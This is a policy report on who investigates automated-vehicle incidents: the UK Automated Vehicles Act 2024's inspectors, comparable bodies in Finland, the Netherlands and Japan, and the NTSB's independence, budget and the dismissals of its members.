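Section 73 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* already provides part of the firewall. An inspector who discloses information from her work, or uses it for a purpose other than the one she obtained it for, commits an offence and can go to prison for up to two years. The same rule applies to anyone who received the information from her, unless she had published it. This would cover a company that leaked a draft report, but would not stop a company from publishing its own version of events from its own logs, as Tesla did after the Mountain View crash.

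Disclosing an inspector's information is not an offence if another law authorises it. The Act lets ministers make regulations to disapply powers in other legislation to obtain this information, which implies that some of those powers would otherwise apply. Until ministers make these regulations, an inspector cannot honestly promise a remote worker that her interview will never reach the police or a court.

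Even under the regulations, inspectors might not be able to promise complete protection. *Automated Vehicles Bill* proposed that the police or a private person could ask a court to release protected material under a "strict public interest test". This resembles the rule in Annex 13, and there are good reasons for it. For example, an interview might reveal a danger that could soon kill someone. The notes also gave self-incriminating information as an example of what regulations might protect, which would matter a great deal to the remote worker.

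The Act gives whoever supplied the information more control over its disclosure than it gives the people the information is about. Someone charged with wrongful disclosure has a defence if the supplier consented. If the company supplied the recording of the remote worker's session, its consent would be enough, even if the recording made her look careless. The company could also give its own copy to the police. For her interview, the defence would depend on her consent, because she supplied that information.

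A firewall also cannot keep the inspector's conclusions from the regulator. Section 68 requires her to report any findings to the transport secretary, who also holds the enforcement powers. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, told Parliament that the transport secretary would decide whether the in-use regulator should investigate an incident and whether to impose a penalty. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) states that the transport secretary may take the government's safety principles into account in those decisions. If the inspector reported that the taxi had braked late because of a setting for wet roads, the regulator would know which documents to demand.

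It would make no sense to withhold a safety report from the safety regulator. But companies will understand that speaking openly to an inspector can lead indirectly to a penalty, and the government should not deny it.

### Findings, blame and recommendations

Under section 68, an inspector may report findings from which readers could infer blame or liability, as long as the report expresses no opinion on either. In the Leeds case, the inspector could write that the company had made the software less sensitive in rain to reduce false alarms and that two engineers had objected, but not that the company was negligent.

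The rule is sensible, but a British report could still read as blame, as the NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Tempe crash did. The order of the findings and words such as "failure" would affect whom people blamed.

The Act requires the inspector to send her findings to the transport secretary but does not itself require anyone to publish them. Section 72 allows inspectors to publish information about their investigations, and regulations can limit how they do so. The Department for Transport has said that reports will be public, and asked whether inspectors should communicate their findings differently while the vehicles are still new. Regulations can also require inspectors to release urgent information before a report is finished, which could matter more than the report itself in a case like the one in Leeds.

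Recommendations will not be binding. Inspectors could address them to a manufacturer, the police or the government, and the department wants inspectors to work with possible recipients to make the recommendations "deliverable and actionable". An inspector who has talked to a manufacturer's engineers is less likely to ask for something impossible. But recipients could also persuade inspectors to weaken a recommendation before the public sees it. Publishing the recipient's comments alongside the final text would make that easier to notice.

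The previous government considered a much worse restriction. According to *Automated Vehicles Bill*, regulations might bar a recommendation if the incident was one of a kind and the proposed action would "significantly hinder" the organisation concerned. Hindrance could include financial distress or having to develop technology that never repaid the investment. A company that cannot afford the change can already refuse, so the restriction would only stop the public from learning what the inspector thought was needed. It is also hard to know early on whether an incident is one of a kind. The Tempe crash was the first of its type, but its causes included weaknesses that another developer could easily have shared. The Department for Transport did not repeat the idea in its 2025 call for evidence.

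### What the regulations still have to settle

The most important gaps concern what happens after an inspector has gathered her evidence.

| Question | What the Act provides | What ministers have proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Can a court use the report or the evidence? | Regulations may decide | In 2024, court-ordered release of protected material under a public interest test |
| Must the report be public? | Regulations may cover publication | Published reports |
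| How long may an investigation take? | Regulations may set a deadline | No period |
| Who may comment on a draft? | Regulations may allow interested people to comment | No detailed rule |
| Must recipients answer a recommendation? | No duty. Regulations may cover how inspectors monitor recommendations and follow them up. | Non-binding recommendations |
| When may the police refuse an inspector? | Regulations may specify | In 2024, when a constable judged that complying would harm an investigation or put someone in danger |

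The use of evidence in court is the most urgent of these. Britain could keep the reports out of civil suits, as American law does with the NTSB's, or it could admit the factual findings and exclude interviews. The second would spare an injured person having to prove facts that a public body had already established, while giving witnesses some protection. Either would be better than leaving the decision to the first judge who faces it.

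A duty to reply to inspectors' recommendations would be a small burden on companies. Without one, a British inspector could get no reply, as happened to the NTSB when it made recommendations to Tesla in 2017. Ministers could probably make a written reply a condition of keeping a vehicle authorised. That condition would not cover a council that had neglected a crossing, or a supplier that held no authorisation, so a general duty in the inspectors' own regulations would be better. But the Act does not expressly mention such a duty, and ministers would need to be sure they had the power to create one.

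The Department for Transport asked for views on several remaining questions, including whether an outside body should review how inspectors use their powers, as the police inspectorate reviews police forces. It left many practical details to a later consultation, on the grounds that safety investigation is already well established.

The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026. The law firm DAC Beachcroft urged the government to follow a "safety-first principle". A reaction published by Traffic Technology Today called for guaranteed access to data after a collision so that claims could be settled fairly, and criticised the words "where necessary" as too vague. The Act already allows the government to make companies share data directly with insurers, which would give insurers less reason to ask for the inspectors' files.

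The government had not published a formal response by 28 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). No response or draft regulations on the inspectors appear to have followed, although the previous government had planned to put those regulations before Parliament by 2026. After MPs debated automated vehicle safety in November, the IMI, a professional body for the motor trade, called for compulsory competence standards for technicians who work on driverless vehicles, according to Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026).

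### When the Act will take effect

Only parts of the Act are in force. The general provisions in Part 7, which include the rules for making regulations, took effect when the Act became law. Sections 55 and 56, which extend existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software, followed on 1 January 2026. Most of Part 5, which creates permits for automated passenger services, came into force on 15 May 2026. Restrictions on advertising a car as "self-driving" when the government has not approved it as such will begin on 7 January 2027.

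Part 3, which contains the inspectors' powers, was still not in force in the version of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* updated to 11 June 2026, and there is no sign that this has changed. Part 1, which covers authorisation and the in-use regulator, was not in force in that version either. Section 2 prevents the government from authorising any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Ministers consulted on a draft from June to September 2026, and Lightwood said they would put the final version to Parliament in 2027.

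The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to implement the Act in 2027 and lists an independent investigation capability among its objectives. *Accelerating automated vehicles*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, gives the target as the second half of 2027. That is a year later than the previous government promised, according to Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027*.

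Passengers may ride in self-driving vehicles before then. In May 2026 the government opened applications for a pilot scheme covering taxi and bus services, and Simmons & Simmons reported that the first services were expected to carry passengers later in the year. The government cannot yet authorise these vehicles, so an incident involving one would fall outside section 62 even if that section were in force. Officials can suspend or withdraw an operator's permit, and the police can investigate a suspected crime. The previous government intended to appoint a few inspectors during the trials to work out their procedures. Inspectors appointed now would have no power to demand a log, and could examine a pilot vehicle's near miss only if the company agreed.

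## Who controls and pays for road investigators: Britain compared with Finland and the Netherlands

A safety investigator can depend on a government for her appointment, her funding, the publication of her reports and action on her recommendations. A minister who fears an embarrassing finding could appoint somebody cautious, pay for too few staff, delay the report or ignore its recommendations, all without ordering the investigator to change the finding.

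For automated vehicle incidents in Britain, the transport secretary will have some control over all four, and will also decide which self-driving vehicles may use the roads. Finland and the Netherlands have given parts of this control to other people.

### What the transport secretary controls

Section 60 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to appoint "one or more persons" as inspectors, so one inspector would be enough. Inspectors must be civil servants and serve on terms the transport secretary decides. The section sets no fixed period of office and gives them no special protection against removal. It creates some distance from ministers because junior inspectors take direction from a senior inspector, but the transport secretary arranges who is senior and can make regulations about how inspectors do their work.

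The Act does not set a budget either, so the inspectors will presumably rely on the department for money. In December 2025 officials were still asking what skills and resources the inspectors would need, according to *Beyond the green light*, the law firm Shoosmiths' summary of the government's call for evidence. A traditional collision investigator can do useful work with a camera and a laser scanner, but someone who can read a developer's logs could probably earn far more working for the developer.

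The minister can also use regulations to decide whether an inspector's report becomes public. Even a clear rule does not guarantee publication. Annex 13 requires countries to publish their final reports on air accidents, within a year if possible. Yet Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reported complaints that national agencies around the world had published too few reports to produce safety recommendations.

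The inspectors will often depend on the minister they work for to act on their recommendations. Suppose a taxi's software passed the government's tests and then braked late at crossings all over Leeds. The most useful recommendation might be to change the tests, and to act on it the transport secretary would have to accept that the tests had been too weak.

That minister also has a public stake in the technology. The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* (2026) argues that automated vehicles could reduce deaths and serious injuries because they "don't get tired, distracted, or drive under the influence". It also describes how the government brought forward the rules for pilot services with no safety driver. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because automated vehicles can also make mistakes that an alert human would not, as when one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco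 street while pulling over.

The Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence covered the whole system, from a chapter called "Getting AVs on the road" to the plans for investigating incidents. Designing everything together has practical benefits, such as making sure that companies keep the data inspectors will want. But it also means that the department planning the investigations wants the vehicles to succeed.

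### The government's answer to Lord Tunnicliffe

When the House of Lords debated the bill on 28 November 2023, the Labour peer Lord Tunnicliffe asked whether an inspector should be able to report independently to Parliament on the effect and safety of automated vehicles.

A week later, transport minister Davies (2023) replied in a letter, *Automated Vehicles Bill 2nd Reading*, that inspectors would work inside the department and ultimately answer to the transport secretary, as the existing investigation branches do. He wrote that the law would protect their investigative work and the integrity of their findings, and that "no single person or organisation can influence an inspector in any way."

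The Act itself provides less protection than that sentence suggests. Nothing in sections 60 to 73 expressly bars a minister from pressing an inspector to drop a case or reconsider a finding. Davies said that provisions "enabled through" the bill would supply the protection, but the department has not yet published the regulations. Rather than offer Parliament the independent report, he pointed to a report on how self-driving vehicles were performing, which Parliament could review each year. The transport secretary, who also authorises the vehicles, must publish that report.

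The comparison with the existing branches is a better argument for separating investigators from regulators. Until 1989 the same part of the transport department regulated ships and investigated their accidents. After the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, the government created the Marine Accident Investigation Branch. Its chief inspector reports directly to the transport secretary, not to the officials who regulate shipping. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs* recommended a similar separation for automated vehicles, with an independent investigation authority alongside the in-use regulator.

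The marine branch has since criticised part of the department. On 24 November 2021 an inflatable boat carrying migrants across the Channel flooded and partly sank, and at least 27 people died. In its report two years later, the branch found that the search was hampered because no surveillance aircraft was available and the authorities had no adequate alternative. It made a recommendation to Border Force and to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which is part of the Department for Transport. Channel crossings were among the most sensitive subjects for the government at the time, so this is good evidence that an investigator inside the department can publish uncomfortable findings.

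It is weaker evidence for automated vehicles. Britain's main safety regulators for aviation and rail are separate from the department, so when the air or rail branch criticises a regulator, it is usually criticising an organisation outside the department. The marine branch is a closer precedent, but the failure it found in the Channel involved planning and equipment. An automated vehicle inspector might have to report that the transport secretary had authorised an unsafe vehicle under a policy that ministers had promised would save lives.

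Announcing an inquiry publicly makes it harder for a minister to suppress the result. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch announces its own inquiries, which in autumn 2026 included ones into a collision with the buffers at Liverpool Street station and a dangerous failure of a computerised train control system near Welshpool. The automated vehicle inspectors could do the same at almost no cost, if the regulations allow it.

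### The road branch that ministers cancelled and revived

Ministers can also prevent an investigator from starting work. On 29 June 2022 the government announced a Road Safety Investigation Branch, following a trial that the RAC Foundation had led with police forces. The RAC Foundation's *Road Safety Investigation Branch to be established* (2022) described a team of specialists who would look for patterns across collisions and study new technology, including driverless vehicles. The branch would sit alongside those for air, marine and rail. According to Auto Express' *Road Safety Investigations Branch announced by Department for Transport*, it would leave investigation at crash scenes to the police.

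The Department for Transport's *Creation of a Road Safety Investigation Branch* (2022), a cost assessment published the same day, gave the plan a net present value of minus £61.3 million, meaning the costs it counted exceeded the benefits it counted by that amount. Business would bear £6.3 million of this. The department values preventing one road death at roughly £2 million, so the branch would have broken even by preventing about 30 more deaths than the assessment allowed for, though nobody could have told the Treasury which deaths those would be. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year.

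The branch needed legislation. RoadPeace, a charity for people bereaved or injured in crashes, reported that the department expected to include it in a Transport Bill, but the government never introduced that bill. In 2023 a roads minister promised to act "as soon as Parliamentary time allows", according to the Victims' Commissioner's *Baroness Newlove requests update on proposed new body to improve road safety*. Helen Newlove, the commissioner at the time, wrote to the transport secretary in November to ask what had happened.

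The minister, Guy Opperman, replied in January 2024. The Victims' Commissioner's *Letter from Minister for Roads and Local Transport* presents his reply as confirmation that the government had cancelled the branch, while the trade magazine Highways later described the plans as "scaled back". Both descriptions are fair, because Opperman kept the plan to investigate automated vehicles but dropped the wider function for the time being. The Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed four months later, provided for no-blame inquiries into vehicles that Britain had not yet authorised, but did not cover the ordinary cars involved in almost every road death.

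The current government revived the branch in a different form in its January 2026 strategy. The Department for Transport argued that there were too many collisions to investigate each one in depth, and that the branch should instead look for patterns in linked data. It would rely mainly on police collision records and an existing programme of in-depth crash studies that the department funds. It would also draw on a pilot project to link police and health records. In her foreword, the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, asked whether people would tolerate so many deaths "on our railways, or in the skies". The government sends inspectors to the scene of serious railway accidents, but the road branch would work mainly from linked data.

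Fleet Service GB's *UK Government Implements Landmark Road Safety Strategy to Slash Deaths by 65%* (2026), a blog post by a fleet management company, says that the government "officially activated" the branch in April 2026. Ministers' answers to MPs show that it had not:

- In February, Greenwood (2026), in *Electric Bicycles*, said that officials were still working out what the branch would do.
- On 24 March, Lightwood (2026), in *Roads*, described only an "intention to establish" it.
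- On 8 June, Greenwood (2026), in *Road Safety Investigation Branch*, said that its operating model was "still to be determined" and that a report on the options was due by the end of the month.

The research firm TRL (2026) still called the branch "proposed" on 30 July, when it asked the government to give the branch independence, expertise, resources and access to data. The department could not give Highways a launch date that summer and said only that it planned to start consulting road safety groups in the autumn.

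MPs had heard doubts about the new version in June. In the Transport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the RAC Foundation's director, Steve Gooding, supported what he called a "light-touch version" but said its resources and access to data were unclear. Jamie Hassall, of the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, thought the branch was the most important thing in the strategy but said it might "just fade away" if the government got it wrong. The committee's inquiry, *Road Safety Strategy*, was still hearing witnesses on 18 November.

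At the June hearing, Steve Cole of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents identified a more basic problem: police collision records deal with who was culpable and contain much less about causes. These records would be one of the branch's core sources, but they may not show, for example, that a driver was at the end of a 40-hour shift. A branch that never visits a crash would depend on what the police chose to record.

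Such a branch could still help with automated vehicles by spotting the kind of road layout that Oxbotica expected several companies' cars to handle badly, but finding out why would require the cars' logs and help from the engineers. The Act allows the automated vehicle inspectors to support other investigators with similar functions, so they could work with the branch. But the 2026 description of the branch no longer mentions driverless vehicles, and nobody has said how the branch and the inspectors would divide the work.

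### Moving an investigator into a regulator

An investigator can also lose its separate status after it has started work. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England without assigning blame, became an independent statutory body in October 2023. In July 2025 the government accepted Penny Dash's recommendation to move it into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes and can prosecute them. Her review of patient safety organisations had found too many of them doing overlapping work. The move required new legislation.

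Dash's complaint was reasonable, because a hospital that receives dozens of recommendations from different bodies may struggle to act on any of them. But HSSIB's *Patient safety investigations* lists the Care Quality Commission among the organisations it has made recommendations to, so after the move HSSIB's investigators would be criticising their own employer. A nurse deciding whether to talk about a drug error would also have to trust the investigators not to pass her account to colleagues in the same organisation who could prosecute her hospital.

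The planned data firewall for automated vehicles is meant to deal with the same problem, because the inspectors and the in-use regulator will both answer to the transport secretary from the start.

### How other countries divide control

Finland, the Netherlands and Japan have each made different choices about who controls an investigator.

| Investigator | Who appoints or oversees it | Who pays | What happens to its findings |
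|---|---|---|---|
| British automated vehicle inspectors | The transport secretary | Probably the transport department | They go to the transport secretary. Regulations will cover publication. |
| Finnish road accident investigation teams | The motor insurers' centre runs them under the transport ministry's general supervision | Motor insurers | They go into a national database used for statistics and research |
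| Dutch Safety Board | The government appoints members by royal decree | The state, through the justice ministry's budget | The board publishes its own reports |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | The transport minister appoints members with parliament's consent | The state, through the transport ministry | The board gives its reports to the minister and publishes them at the same time |

Finland has investigated road deaths in this way since 1968, and now does so under an act that took effect in 2017. A regional team examines every fatal road crash. Its members typically include a police officer, a doctor, a vehicle engineer, a road engineer and a psychologist, and they do not consider guilt or compensation. A separate authority linked to the justice ministry handles air, rail and marine accidents.

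Finland's example casts doubt on Britain's claim that it has too many crashes to investigate. No country could study every collision in depth, but Finland made the task manageable by having its teams investigate the fatal ones. It has around 200 road deaths a year in a population of 5.6 million. Britain had 1,538 in 2025, which is fewer per person, so investigating its fatal crashes would be no greater a burden relative to its population.

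Motor insurers pay for the Finnish investigations with money they collect through compulsory insurance. This gives the teams a steadier income than a ministry's annual budget would, and a minister who disliked a finding could not easily cut it off. But insurers have a financial interest in the findings, because a report that identified software as a cause could help them recover money from a manufacturer. If Britain copied this funding model, it would need to keep insurers away from the choice of cases and the evidence.

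Britain should not copy Finland's rule of investigating only fatal crashes, at least for automated vehicles. That rule would have excluded the incidents in Austin where they passed stopped school buses, and the Cruise crash in San Francisco, which the pedestrian survived.

The Dutch Safety Board is more independent of ministers. It began work in 2005 as an independent administrative body, which means it carries out a public task without taking a minister's orders on individual cases. It can investigate almost any field, from aviation to hospitals, and it chooses its own subjects apart from some compulsory cases. It does not assign blame. A public authority that receives a recommendation must state its position within six months, and any other recipient must do so within a year. The British Act contains no such duty.

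In 2019 the board used this freedom to examine vehicle automation in general. Its report, *Who Is in Control?*, concentrated on driver assistance in cars already on sale. The board found that these systems could create new risks as well as remove old ones, partly because drivers had to supervise technology they did not fully understand. It criticised manufacturers and governments for letting the systems onto the road without paying enough attention to those risks.

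The subject was awkward for the Dutch government because its vehicle authority had granted the European approval for Tesla's cars. British inspectors could also publish a general study, since the Act lets them produce information about the safety of authorised vehicles. But driver assistance would fall outside their main purpose, and the minister who authorised the vehicles could limit how they published.

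The Dutch board's independence is limited because the state still sets its budget, though not through the transport ministry. The board also cannot force anyone to act on its recommendations. Many of the changes it wanted in 2019 concerned vehicle rules that countries agree internationally, so even a supportive Dutch minister could only argue for them.

### Japan's proposal

Japan has considered having its existing transport safety board investigate automated vehicle accidents, as the NTSB does in the United States. The idea came from a government working group that reported in May 2024. The transport ministry (MLIT) then set out the main choices in a discussion paper, *運輸安全委員会における自動運転車に係る事故調査体制案について*. Whether the board investigates an accident might depend on the harm caused, such as a death or serious injury, and on how automated the vehicle was. One suggested threshold was "level 4", at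 which a vehicle drives itself within set conditions without needing a human to take over.

Japan does not appear to have made the change by spring 2026. In March, JTSB (2026), the board's account of its work, still referred only to air, rail and sea transport. It is unclear whether the law has changed since.

Under the ministry's proposal, companies would report accidents to the transport minister, who would need the reports anyway to decide whether to take action against an operator. The minister would then pass the reports on to the board. Companies would have to report only once, but the board would hear about a crash only through the ministry that regulates the vehicles.

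Japan's aviation safety campaigners already complain about a similar arrangement. In its list of safety requests, *2026年総合安全要請* (2026), JFAS objects that the ministry's aviation bureau, not the board, decides which events count as accidents. The bureau sometimes decides weeks later, after learning that a passenger had broken a bone, and JFAS suspects that the delay harms the investigation. JFAS also repeats an earlier request that the board become fully independent of the ministry and hire its own staff.

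## The NTSB's independence from government and its limits

Britain's inspectors will work inside the department that authorises self-driving vehicles. The NTSB began in a similar position. Congress created it in the 1966 law that set up the Department of Transportation, and it opened in 1967 as part of that department. Congress separated the board from the department with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, after a Senate committee found that officials had pressured the board and its staff.

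The NTSB is still separate from the Department of Transportation. But since May 2025 President Trump has dismissed two of its five members, and a federal judge has ruled that Congress cannot limit his power to do so. There is no evidence so far that either dismissal affected an investigation of an automated vehicle.

### What went wrong before 1974

The 1966 law required the board to act independently of the transport secretary. Congress put it inside the secretary's department because it would have fewer than 300 staff and a large department could handle its personnel and accounts more cheaply. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill to separate the two, describes how this arrangement failed.

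In October 1970 the two most senior officials of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked the board to let the agency rewrite accident reports before publication. They objected to an unpublished report that held the FAA, which runs air traffic control, partly responsible for a 1969 mid-air collision that killed more than 80 people. The board refused. The committee thought the request had seemed reasonable to the officials because the FAA and the board belonged to the same department and had offices in the same building.

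White House aides then pressed the board's chairman, John Reed, to get rid of his executive director, a career civil servant and a Democrat. In January 1971 a former aide to a Republican senator, who had no experience in aviation safety, arrived as a consultant and apparently began signing letters as executive director. The real director eventually left, and the consultant did nearly the same job under the title "general manager". According to testimony, he told the accident investigators that the White House had sent him to "straighten the Board out", and he tried without success to change the definition of probable cause.

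In March 1973 the board was considering whether its annual report should again say that its place in the department made people doubt its independence. An assistant transport secretary warned Reed that the administration might discipline Republican members if the report said so. Reed passed the warning on. When the committee asked all five members about this, their letters disagreed. William Haley wrote that Reed had also told him the board should avoid criticising the FAA in public. Isabel Burgess wrote that Reed had not used the word "discipline" with her. Reed wrote that the assistant secretary had later told him to ignore the threat.

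None of the five letters reported pressure over an accident report's findings, and three expressly denied knowing of any. In a memo reproduced in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15223* (1975), the budget office also told President Ford that "no one appears to doubt" the board's independence in investigating accidents. But Reed had told the committee that he had not thought the FAA's request to rewrite reports serious enough to mention, so members' accounts did not reliably show whether anyone had tried to interfere.

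The committee considered the appearance of independence as important as actual independence. If the public thought the board worked for the department, they would have little reason to believe a report that cleared the department of responsibility. The third part of the resulting law, Congress' *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1975), is the Independent Safety Board Act, in which Congress found that an agency could not properly do the board's work unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency".

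Throughout these events, the 1966 law allowed the President to dismiss members only for stated reasons. But the White House could put pressure on members without dismissing them, because it could influence who ran the staff and members knew they would need the President's support for another term. Reed told one member about the threat partly because that member would soon be up for reappointment.

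### What the law protects and what it leaves to others

The table compares the board's main protections with the powers that other people hold over it.

| Subject | Protection for the board | Power held by others |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five members, with no more than three from one party. At least three must have relevant technical expertise. | The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them. |
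| Terms | Five years, with one term ending each year | The President designates the chair, with the Senate's consent, and the vice chair. |
| Dismissal | Only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" | The President, after the 2026 rulings, can dismiss members without a reason. |
| Money | The board sends its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the President. | Congress decides the budget each year and periodically renews the board's authorisation. |
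| Evidence | The board can issue subpoenas. | Only the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce them. |
| Reports | Members debate major reports in public, and civil courts cannot use the reports in damages suits. | Recipients can refuse the recommendations. |

The ban on using reports in damages suits protects the board as well as witnesses. If a finding could determine who paid millions of dollars, companies would have a much stronger reason to press board members to change it.

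The limit on members from one party does not guarantee a bipartisan board, because the board needs only three members to act and all three may belong to the same party. A President could therefore dismiss everyone from the other party, leave two seats empty and still have a working board, as long as the Senate had confirmed three members of the President's party.

Empty seats are common because confirmation can be slow. President Biden first nominated Alvin Brown in August 2022, and the Senate confirmed him 19 months later. A member whose term has ended may stay until a successor takes office, which keeps the board running but leaves that member waiting for the President to decide who will fill the seat.

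The board's dependence on the Attorney General has rarely mattered. Democracy Forward's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), a court brief for Brown, reports finding only one lawsuit over an NTSB subpoena, from 1989. But if a robotaxi company refused to hand over its logs, the board would need help from the Attorney General, whom the President can dismiss.

Congress periodically passes a reauthorisation law to renew the board's spending limits, and it can use that law to change the board's powers. In highway cases, the board must also coordinate with any state inquiry, and it relies on state and local police for some evidence, such as the phone records in the Tempe case.

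### Two dismissals and a retirement

Brown, a former mayor of Jacksonville, Florida, was the board's vice chairman in 2025 and had led its response to a 17-vehicle pile-up in Austin. On 5 May 2025, almost 20 months before his term was due to end, the White House dismissed him immediately in a one-sentence email that gave no reason. He sued in June. In December he added a claim of racial discrimination, arguing that the administration had dismissed Black commissioners across the government. According to Fortune (2025), the White House maintained that Trump had acted within his rights.

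On 6 March 2026 the White House dismissed NTSB member Todd Inman, a Republican and a public face of the inquiry into the 2025 collision near Washington. In the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026), Inman said he was given no reason. The next day the White House accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the board's meetings. He rejected this account, according to The New Republic's *Ousted Republican NTSB Member Rejects White House Story on His Firing* (2026).

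If those accusations were true, the President could probably have dismissed Inman under the old rule, since missing half the meetings sounds like neglect of duty. The rule would still have mattered, because Inman could have asked a court to check whether the accusations were true.

John DeLeeuw, a former airline safety executive, took Brown's seat on 16 March. Then the new vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced he would retire on 2 October, less than five months after the Senate had confirmed him for another term. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported that the announcement gave no reason for the timing. Unless someone else joined first, Graham's departure would leave three members, the minimum for the board to act, and one more vacancy would prevent it from adopting any report. Two of the three, including the chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, are Democrats, so the changes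 up to that point had not given the President's party a majority.

### The argument for presidential control

Brown's case depended on a dispute about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to protect FTC members from dismissal without cause, and many similar agencies relied on that decision. Trump dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, and she sued. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision.

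Chief Justice John Roberts' majority opinion starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to "a President" and makes him responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. No President can do that alone, so he acts through officials. If he cannot dismiss them, he cannot properly supervise them, and voters cannot fairly hold him responsible for what they do. Lucas and O'Neil (2026), in *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State*, quote Roberts' point that some framers wanted a council to share executive power, but the convention chose a single President.

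On this view, it makes no difference that an agency is expert, bipartisan or well run, because the Constitution settles who controls executive power and Congress cannot give that control to someone else in the hope of better decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the majority described *Humphrey's Executor* as an anomaly that the court had narrowed over the years.

The argument could also apply to the NTSB. Besides giving advice, the board can issue subpoenas, make binding rules on reporting accidents and preserving wreckage, and decide appeals from pilots who have lost their licences. Its members also choose which hazards deserve attention. If they chose badly without neglecting their duties, the old rule would have kept the President from replacing them until their terms ended, even though the public might well have blamed him for the result.

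### The argument for protecting the members

Brown's lawyers argued their case before the Supreme Court changed the law, but much of their reasoning is about what the NTSB does. The board can only recommend safety changes, and the transport secretary, whom the President can dismiss at any time, decides whether to follow the recommendations sent to the department. The President therefore already controls the binding decisions.

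A President can have considerable influence over the board without dismissing anyone, because one member's term ends each year and a President can normally fill four of the five seats in a single presidential term. Congress had protected the leaders of some agencies from dismissal since at least 1887, and Presidents had signed many of those protections into law.

The lawyers compared the board's investigations to work that Congress could give to one of its own committees, and the licence appeals to the work of a court. The FAA is a party to those appeals, and a pilot needs to trust that the people deciding the case do not fear the President, who controls the FAA. The appeals are also a small part of the board's work. Seven of its 445 staff worked in the office that hears them first.

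A practical argument for protecting board members from dismissal comes from the 1974 Act. The board may have to criticise the President's officials, and members will find that harder if he can dismiss them for it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her *Slaughter* dissent that the decision "reshapes our government" (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*).

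The accountability argument for letting the President dismiss officials is much weaker for the NTSB than for an agency that can punish companies, because voters lose little control over government if the President cannot dismiss someone who only recommends changes. But the constitutional argument does not depend on how much power an official has. If the majority's reasoning applies without exceptions, even a small executive power belongs to the President.

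Roberts seemed to leave one possible exception. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes him as writing that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, but "may not foist those agencies upon the President". In December 2025, a federal appeals court had also singled out investigating and reporting to Congress as work that Congress could give its own committees (opinion published by Democracy Docket, 2025). Reporting to Congress is part of the NTSB's job, so Brown had a better claim to an exception than most dismissed officials. But the NTSB also works for the public, makes rules and decides appeals, and these roles do not easily fit an agency that assists Congress.

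On 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Brown's case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, she held that NTSB members wield executive power, so Congress cannot protect them from being fired by the President. She also rejected the discrimination claim because the firing was neutral on its face, though Brown may be able to bring that claim again. The same day she dismissed his separate attempt to remove DeLeeuw from the seat.

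The court docket, last updated on 16 November, showed no appeal. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the NTSB, so a higher court could still treat it differently from the FTC. But Brown's term ends on 31 December 2026, and an appeal would almost certainly come too late to return him to work. For now, the law still contains the wording that limits dismissals, but members cannot rely on it.

Congress could try to use Roberts' exception by moving the investigators into the legislative branch. They could still report on accidents, but Congress would probably have to give licence appeals and binding rules to another body. The investigators would also depend more directly on whichever party controlled Congress.

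### Money and staff

The NTSB asked Congress for $145 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as it received in 2025, to pay for the equivalent of 445 full-time staff. It noted that this was $3 million less than Congress had authorised. An authorisation sets the maximum, and the board receives only what Congress later appropriates.

The President requested $187 million for 2027, according to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* (2026). The request includes $42 million in one-time funding, which makes the increase look larger than it is. The other $145 million would again pay for 445 staff. If costs rose by 2% a year, an unchanged budget would buy about 4% less in 2027 than in 2025.

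In FLYING's *No DOGE Cuts at NTSB, Chair Says* (March 2025), Homendy said the board needed 485 to 500 staff. With 445, it would be 8% to 11% short. She also said that the administration had exempted the board from a program encouraging federal employees to resign, and that she had kept her workforce. The board has therefore avoided the cuts made elsewhere in the government, but it has not received money for the staff Homendy wanted.

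It is unclear how many of the NTSB's 445 employees investigate highway crashes. The total also includes people who work on aviation, rail, marine and pipeline accidents, as well as lawyers, managers and other support staff. A large air disaster can take up people and money that the board might otherwise have used to investigate road crashes, so its work on automated vehicles can suffer without anyone ordering it to neglect them.

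The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not agreed on funding. The NTSB could still respond to a major accident, and it sent a team when a UPS cargo plane crashed in Kentucky on 4 November. Inman oversaw the start of the inquiry (Fortune, 2026). The shutdown's effect on less urgent work, including highway investigations already under way, is harder to establish.

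NHTSA opened its first inquiry into Waymo and school buses in October, during the government shutdown, while the NTSB did not begin its own until January. A simpler explanation for the gap than the shutdown is that the case became a much stronger candidate for an NTSB investigation once Waymo's vehicles kept passing school buses after the November software update.

### Is there evidence of interference?

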